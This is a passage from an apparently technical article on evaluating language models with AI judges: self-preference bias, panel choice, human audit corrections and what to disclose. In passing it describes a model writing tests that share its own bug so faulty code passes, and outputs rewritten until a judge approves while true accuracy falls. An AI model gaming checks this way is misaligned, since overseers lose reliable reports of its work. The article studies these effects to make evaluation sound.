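The simplest improvement is to remove the candidate's own model and its close relatives from the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the model families on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

Removing only each candidate's own model from its panel can make scores incomparable when the candidates are also judges. Suppose the available judges are models A, B and C, and the candidates are A and B. B and C would then score A, while A and C would score B. If A gives everyone 1 point more than B does, candidate B's average rises by half a point relative to candidate A's, regardless of the quality of their answers. Leaving both A and B out of both panels is better. If that leaves too few judges, the evaluator can instead adjust each judge's scores before averaging them, by subtracting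 that judge's average score on a common set of answers from other models.

The same rule applies to a baseline for measuring a judge's bias. Suppose a judge gives its own answer a 9 and four other judges give that answer an average of 8, so the judge is 1 point above its peers. If the baseline includes the judge's own score, the average becomes 8.2 and the measured bias falls to 0.8. In a panel of n judges, including that score multiplies the measured bias by (n − 1)/n, which is a 20% reduction with five judges.

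*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared each judge's scores with the average of the other judges' scores. Five models wrote assessments of how risky different kinds of merchants are for a payment network, then scored all the assessments out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the other judges' average. Including its own scores in that average would have reduced the gap to about 0.62.

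The other judges can still be wrong when a model is excluded from judging its own work. On average, the models scored the same assessments 0.46 points higher than 26 payment experts did. GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points lower than its peers did, which made it seem too hard on itself, but its score was within 0.01 points of the experts' average. Gemini's bias was larger when measured against the experts' scores (1.14 points) than against its peers' scores.

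### Choosing the members

Replacing one judge with a less accurate one can make a panel more accurate if the new judge makes different mistakes from the rest. Suppose two judges' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The average of their scores has an error variance of 0.9. Replacing one of them with a judge whose errors have a variance of 1.3 but a correlation of only 0.3 with the remaining judge's lowers this to about 0.75.

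*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* tested panels of five and seven judges on four datasets. It started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In all eight tests, this raised both the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the variety measure, by 25% to 56%. The judges removed had ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. However, the study chose each panel from thousands of possibilities using the same items it then scored the panel on, so the small gains in accuracy may be partly luck.

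An evaluator can use the same approach and then check the chosen panel on fresh items. Every available judge marks all the items, which are ideally real outputs from the candidates. The evaluator uses half of them to find the panel with the most accurate vote, then measures that panel's accuracy on the other half. Roughly 500 labelled items are enough for this, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable with about 200 to 300. The evaluator should also use the second half to measure how often every judge on the panel is wrong about the same item, because no vote can correct those mistakes.

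Small panels are usually enough. In Kohli's study, an average group of five judges had an effective number of 1.96, compared with 2.18 for all nine. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the full panel slightly more accurate. Different models are also a better use of money than different prompts. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

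Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of judges is less than half the panel's size, but this rule mostly flags large panels. At a correlation of 0.391 between judges, panels of two or three pass and larger panels fail, even though the judges are equally dependent in each case.

### When one judge is better

A single judge is better than a panel when it is clearly more accurate than the other judges, because they can outvote it. This can happen even when the judges' errors are uncorrelated. If three independent judges are 95%, 75% and 75% accurate on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is right only about 92% of the time.

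The evaluator needs labels, not just a judge's general reputation for accuracy, to know which judge to trust, because the best judge can differ between datasets. Among Kohli's judges, Qwen3 32B was best on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. The evaluator should also check that the chosen judge keeps its lead on labelled items not used to choose it.

A panel is easier to justify when its scores will also be used to select outputs. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The panel's average score picked a correct answer on 10% of the problems and the best single judge on 7.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the single judge overrated its chosen answers significantly more than the panel did, because selection could favor answers that benefited from its individual errors as well as from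 the errors it shared with the other judges.

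## Correcting a score with human labels and other outside evidence

A panel of judges can't reveal a mistake that all its members make, so an evaluator eventually needs evidence from outside the panel. Evidence is independent if it could have contradicted the grader and nobody used it to train the candidate or select its output.

Suppose an AI judge approves a related model's summary of a court ruling. If both models misread the same legal term, the approval is weak evidence that the summary is accurate, because the judge would approve it despite the error. A lawyer who reads the ruling could reject the summary. But if the developer had trained the summariser on that lawyer's ratings, the summariser might have learned what the lawyer tends to overlook.

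### Code, proofs, outcomes and people

Running a program and comparing its output with the correct output gives strong evidence, because persuasive comments in the code can't change the output. But the output that the test treats as correct may be wrong. A model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year may write a calendar program with that error and then a test that expects 29 February 1900, and the program will pass.

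Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests a language model wrote after seeing faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlates only weakly with bug detection when the tests are generated from buggy code. Working out the expected results from a plain-language specification helps, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that people still have to check those results.

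A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Training a model against the checker does no harm, since an accepted proof is valid however the model found it. Training against evidence is a problem only when the evidence contains mistakes that the model can learn to exploit. But the checker can't establish that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so someone has to read the statement even if nobody reads the proof. For example, if a model translates the problem and accidentally requires a number to be both above 10 and below 5, any claim about such numbers is trivially true, and the checker will accept a worthless proof.

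Measured outcomes show what happens when people use a system. Dietz and colleagues describe how Canva, a design-software company, tests its search engine. A language model invents a document and a query that someone looking for it might type. The developers therefore know the right answer in advance and need no judge, much like interpretability researchers who study a mechanism they built into a model. Later, an A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one. Outcomes can still be poor measures of quality. For example, people also click on results because their titles are appealing, so a search engine tuned to raise clicks may learn to favour such titles.

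Human labels suit almost any task, but they are easy to contaminate. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Scoring the model against the assisted labels instead of unaided ones raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

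A simple safeguard is to have people make their own judgment before they see the model's output, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. The output was still useful at that stage, because people had missed about half the cases of many labels and the model found some of them. An expert then reviewed items on which the people and the model disagreed. Having the expert also review a random sample of the items on which they agreed would help catch mistakes common to both.

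Human labellers may also share a judge's bias toward fluent, confident writing, even if they never see its verdict. A policy trained on human preferences may have learned to please people like those who later label its answers. Giving labellers the source documents and enough time to check each claim should make their labels depend less on style.

### The audit correction

Labelling every output usually costs too much. The evaluator can instead have the judge mark everything and have people label a random subset, the *audit sample*. The standard way of combining the two is *prediction-powered inference*:

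corrected score = judge's average on all outputs − (judge's average − people's average, both on the audit sample)

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 2,000 outputs. On 200 audited outputs, it passes 81% and people pass 70%, so the judge's pass rate is 11 points too high. The corrected score is 82 − 11 = 71%.

The calculation can also be written as 70 + (82 − 81) = 71. The judge's scores only adjust the human average, raising it by one point because the audited outputs were slightly worse than the full set. The judge's inflation is in both the 82 and the 81 and cancels out, so even a judge closely related to the candidate doesn't bias the result.

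Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected score:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − e²)/n

Here p is the judge's pass rate on N outputs, d is the share of the n audited outputs on which the judge and people disagree, and e is the judge's excess. If they disagree on 15% of the audited outputs, the variance is 0.82 × 0.18/2,000 + (0.15 − 0.11²)/200, or about 0.00076. The standard error is the square root of this, about 2.8 points. (The formula treats the audited outputs as separate from the 2,000, which slightly overstates the error if they overlap.)

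The 200 human labels alone would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Reducing that to 2.8 points without the judge would take about 75 more labels. Having the judge mark more outputs would barely help, because over 90% of the variance comes from the small audit sample.

A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's adjustment to minimise the variance of the score. In the example, the best weight is about two thirds, which gives a score of 70.7% with a standard error of 2.6 points. Matching that standard error without the judge would take about 110 more human labels.

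An older correction from epidemiology estimates how often the judge passes correct outputs and how often it passes incorrect ones, then solves for the accuracy that would produce the judge's overall pass rate. In the example, the judge passes 136 of the 140 audited outputs that people pass and 26 of the 60 that people reject. The corrected score is about 72%, but its standard error is 4.3 points, which is larger than the standard error from using the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method in large samples.

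Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, stresses that the evaluator must choose the audited outputs at random for the correction to work. Auditing only doubtful outputs would measure the judge's excess where it is least typical. The evaluator also mustn't adjust the judge's prompt after looking at the audited outputs, because the judge would then match the human labels more closely on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

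Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per candidate and reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. Thirty labels still leave a wide margin of error, about 13 points in the example. In a small audit, the judge may also agree with the human labels on every output, and the formula then treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing the addition.

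### A separate correction for each candidate

A judge's excess can differ between candidates. In the earlier example of a judge that was lenient towards a related model, the excess was 11.5 points for the related model and 1.25 for the unrelated one. Subtracting each model's excess from its score gives the true accuracies, 70% for the related model and 75% for the unrelated one. Subtracting the average excess from both would leave the related model 5.25 points ahead, because it wouldn't change the gap between the scores.

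Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can even make the comparison worse. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the more accurate model, Gemma 3, 12.7 points behind Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler applied the epidemiological correction with one set of error rates for both models, Gemma 3 fell 33 points behind. Separate corrections with PPI++ put it 14.9 points ahead, but the 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, narrowly excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. The judge passed Gemma 3's right answers only about 9 points more often than its wrong ones, so its verdicts were weak evidence of which answers were right.

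In a simulated example from Arawjo, a developer tests instructions that make a chatbot write more plainly. The new version is truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but its answers are shorter and the judge rewards length. The judge therefore scores the two versions almost the same (a difference of −0.08 points), even though its scores agree closely with human scores overall. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels for each version gives a difference of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

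Comparing candidates takes more labels than scoring one. If two corrected scores each have a standard error of 2.8 points, their difference has a margin of error of about 7.7 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 550 labels per candidate. When the candidates answer the same prompts, having people label both answers to each audited prompt makes the comparison more precise, because the prompt's difficulty affects both scores and partly cancels out.

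The evaluator has to repeat the audit when a candidate system changes, including when its developer adds the judge to it. In the Umbrela simulation, for example, a correction estimated on the original search systems would no longer have fitted them after re-ranking.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score new models without human labels for their outputs. Its statistical model assumes that each language model has some level of several hidden skills, and that each rater, human or automatic, weights those skills differently. The method estimates the skills from automatic ratings and uses a small set of human labels to estimate how people weight them. It accurately predicted the average human scores of models for which it had no human labels.

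Like MINTADJUST, the method assumes that the usual relationship between automatic and human ratings holds for the new model. This assumption may fail if the developer trained the new model on one of the automatic raters' scores. The method is therefore better for choosing which candidates to audit than for replacing the audit.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much a judge can reduce the need for human labels. With pass-or-fail scores, a random audit sample and any unbiased way of combining the judge's verdicts with human labels, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This limit holds however many outputs the judge marks.

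They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the candidate's answers are. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

The limit arises because a good candidate makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, and three judges each give 90 correct verdicts:

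| The judge's ten mistakes | ρ² | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 right answers but catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 1.8 labels |
| Rejects 5 right answers and passes 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.25 labels |
| Passes all 10 wrong answers | 0 | 1 label |

Even the judge that catches every wrong answer rejects 20 answers, only half of them wrong. The judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong. A shared mechanism moves a judge towards the second case, because the judge tends to pass the candidate's mistakes. The shared mechanism therefore inflates the raw score and makes the judge less useful for correcting it.

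A judge can save more human labels when judging is easier than answering, for example because the judge has the right answers. If it makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. In the audit example, the judge is wrong on 15% of outputs and the candidate on 30%, so the limit is four, but each label was only as useful as about 1.5 labels without the judge. Auditing each subject separately may also help, because the judge can be better than the candidate in some subjects.

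In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, each label combined with a model's judgments was worth fewer than two labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Dorner and colleagues analyzed MMLU's 57 subjects separately, with Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, each label was worth more than two in only six subjects. The limit matters most for the newest models, since evaluators may have no better model to use as the judge.

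### Whether one model can fill both roles

Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer, says in the AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model* (2025) that a developer can usually use one model both to run a product and to judge it, because the judge has a narrower job, such as deciding whether a reply gives the refund deadline. The important measures are how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it rejects bad ones, on labelled examples that were not used to design it. If both rates are high, switching to another provider may not be worth the effort.

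In Dietz's view, a judge can be trusted only if it is independent of the system it grades, meaning that the two share no model family, prompts or training signals. Dietz also asks for narrow questions, human-written test material that a model can't guess, and fresh human labels in every round.

Husain and Dietz both rely on human labels and favour narrow questions. But Husain advises the developer of a single product, while Dietz writes about leaderboards, where many systems compete and any of them can adopt the judge.

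If the labelled examples are the product's own outputs, they already show whether the judge misses the product's mistakes, which supports Husain's position. The half-point difference in *Eval-Pair Matrix* also suggests that using the same model for the product and the judge can be harmless. Mistral Large's results in Fiedler's biology test showed that an unrelated judge isn't necessarily better.

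The evidence for Dietz's position comes mainly from systems that contain the judge, such as those re-ranked with Umbrela. Dietz and colleagues also report that Valence, an AI coaching company, found that LLM judges rated its coaching as more effective than humans did. Valence now uses separate models for coaching and scoring, and checks the scores against human labels.

A judge that meets Husain's standard can still stop being informative. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's replies are right, and the judge passes 95% of right replies and 10% of wrong ones. The developer then has the chatbot rewrite every rejected reply until the judge passes it. If each rewrite is an independent attempt with the same chances, accuracy rises to almost 99% and the judge's score to 100%. The product has improved, and the score overstates its accuracy by only about 1 point. But if an update later cut the accuracy of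 each attempt to 70%, the accuracy of the final replies would fall to about 96% while the judge's score stayed at 100%.

Comparisons of raw scores can be misleading even when the judge agrees closely with people and plays no part in the system. In the audit example, Cohen's kappa is about 0.60, close to what researchers conventionally call substantial agreement, but the raw score is 11 points too high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass-or-fail scores, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to finding a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

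One model can therefore fill both roles if the developer audits its verdicts on current outputs, corrects the score, and keeps the judge out of the product and its training. For a leaderboard, an unrelated judge is better, but each candidate still needs its own audit.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge a corrected score only if they know how the evaluator produced it. Fiedler and Arawjo both provide reporting checklists, which ask for the judge's error rates or its correlation with human labels as well as the final score. Adding the links between grader and candidate and the history of selection gives the following list, with hypothetical entries for the audit example:

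| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, prompt and settings |
| Links | Same developer as the candidate; the candidate's training data includes 20,000 of the judge's answers |
| Selection history | The developer chose among eight versions using a different judge, and no grader selected individual outputs |
| Audit | 200 of 2,000 outputs, drawn at random; two people labelled each one without seeing the judge's verdict |
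| Judge's errors in the audit | Passed 136 of 140 right outputs and 26 of 60 wrong ones |
| Scores | Raw 82%; corrected 71% (95% interval 65.6% to 76.4%); human labels alone 70% |

A comparison needs these entries for every candidate. Fiedler adds that when a judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the evaluator should weaken the claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. If the developer of the judge or the candidate hasn't published its training data, the evaluator should list that link as unknown, because omitting it would suggest that no link exists.
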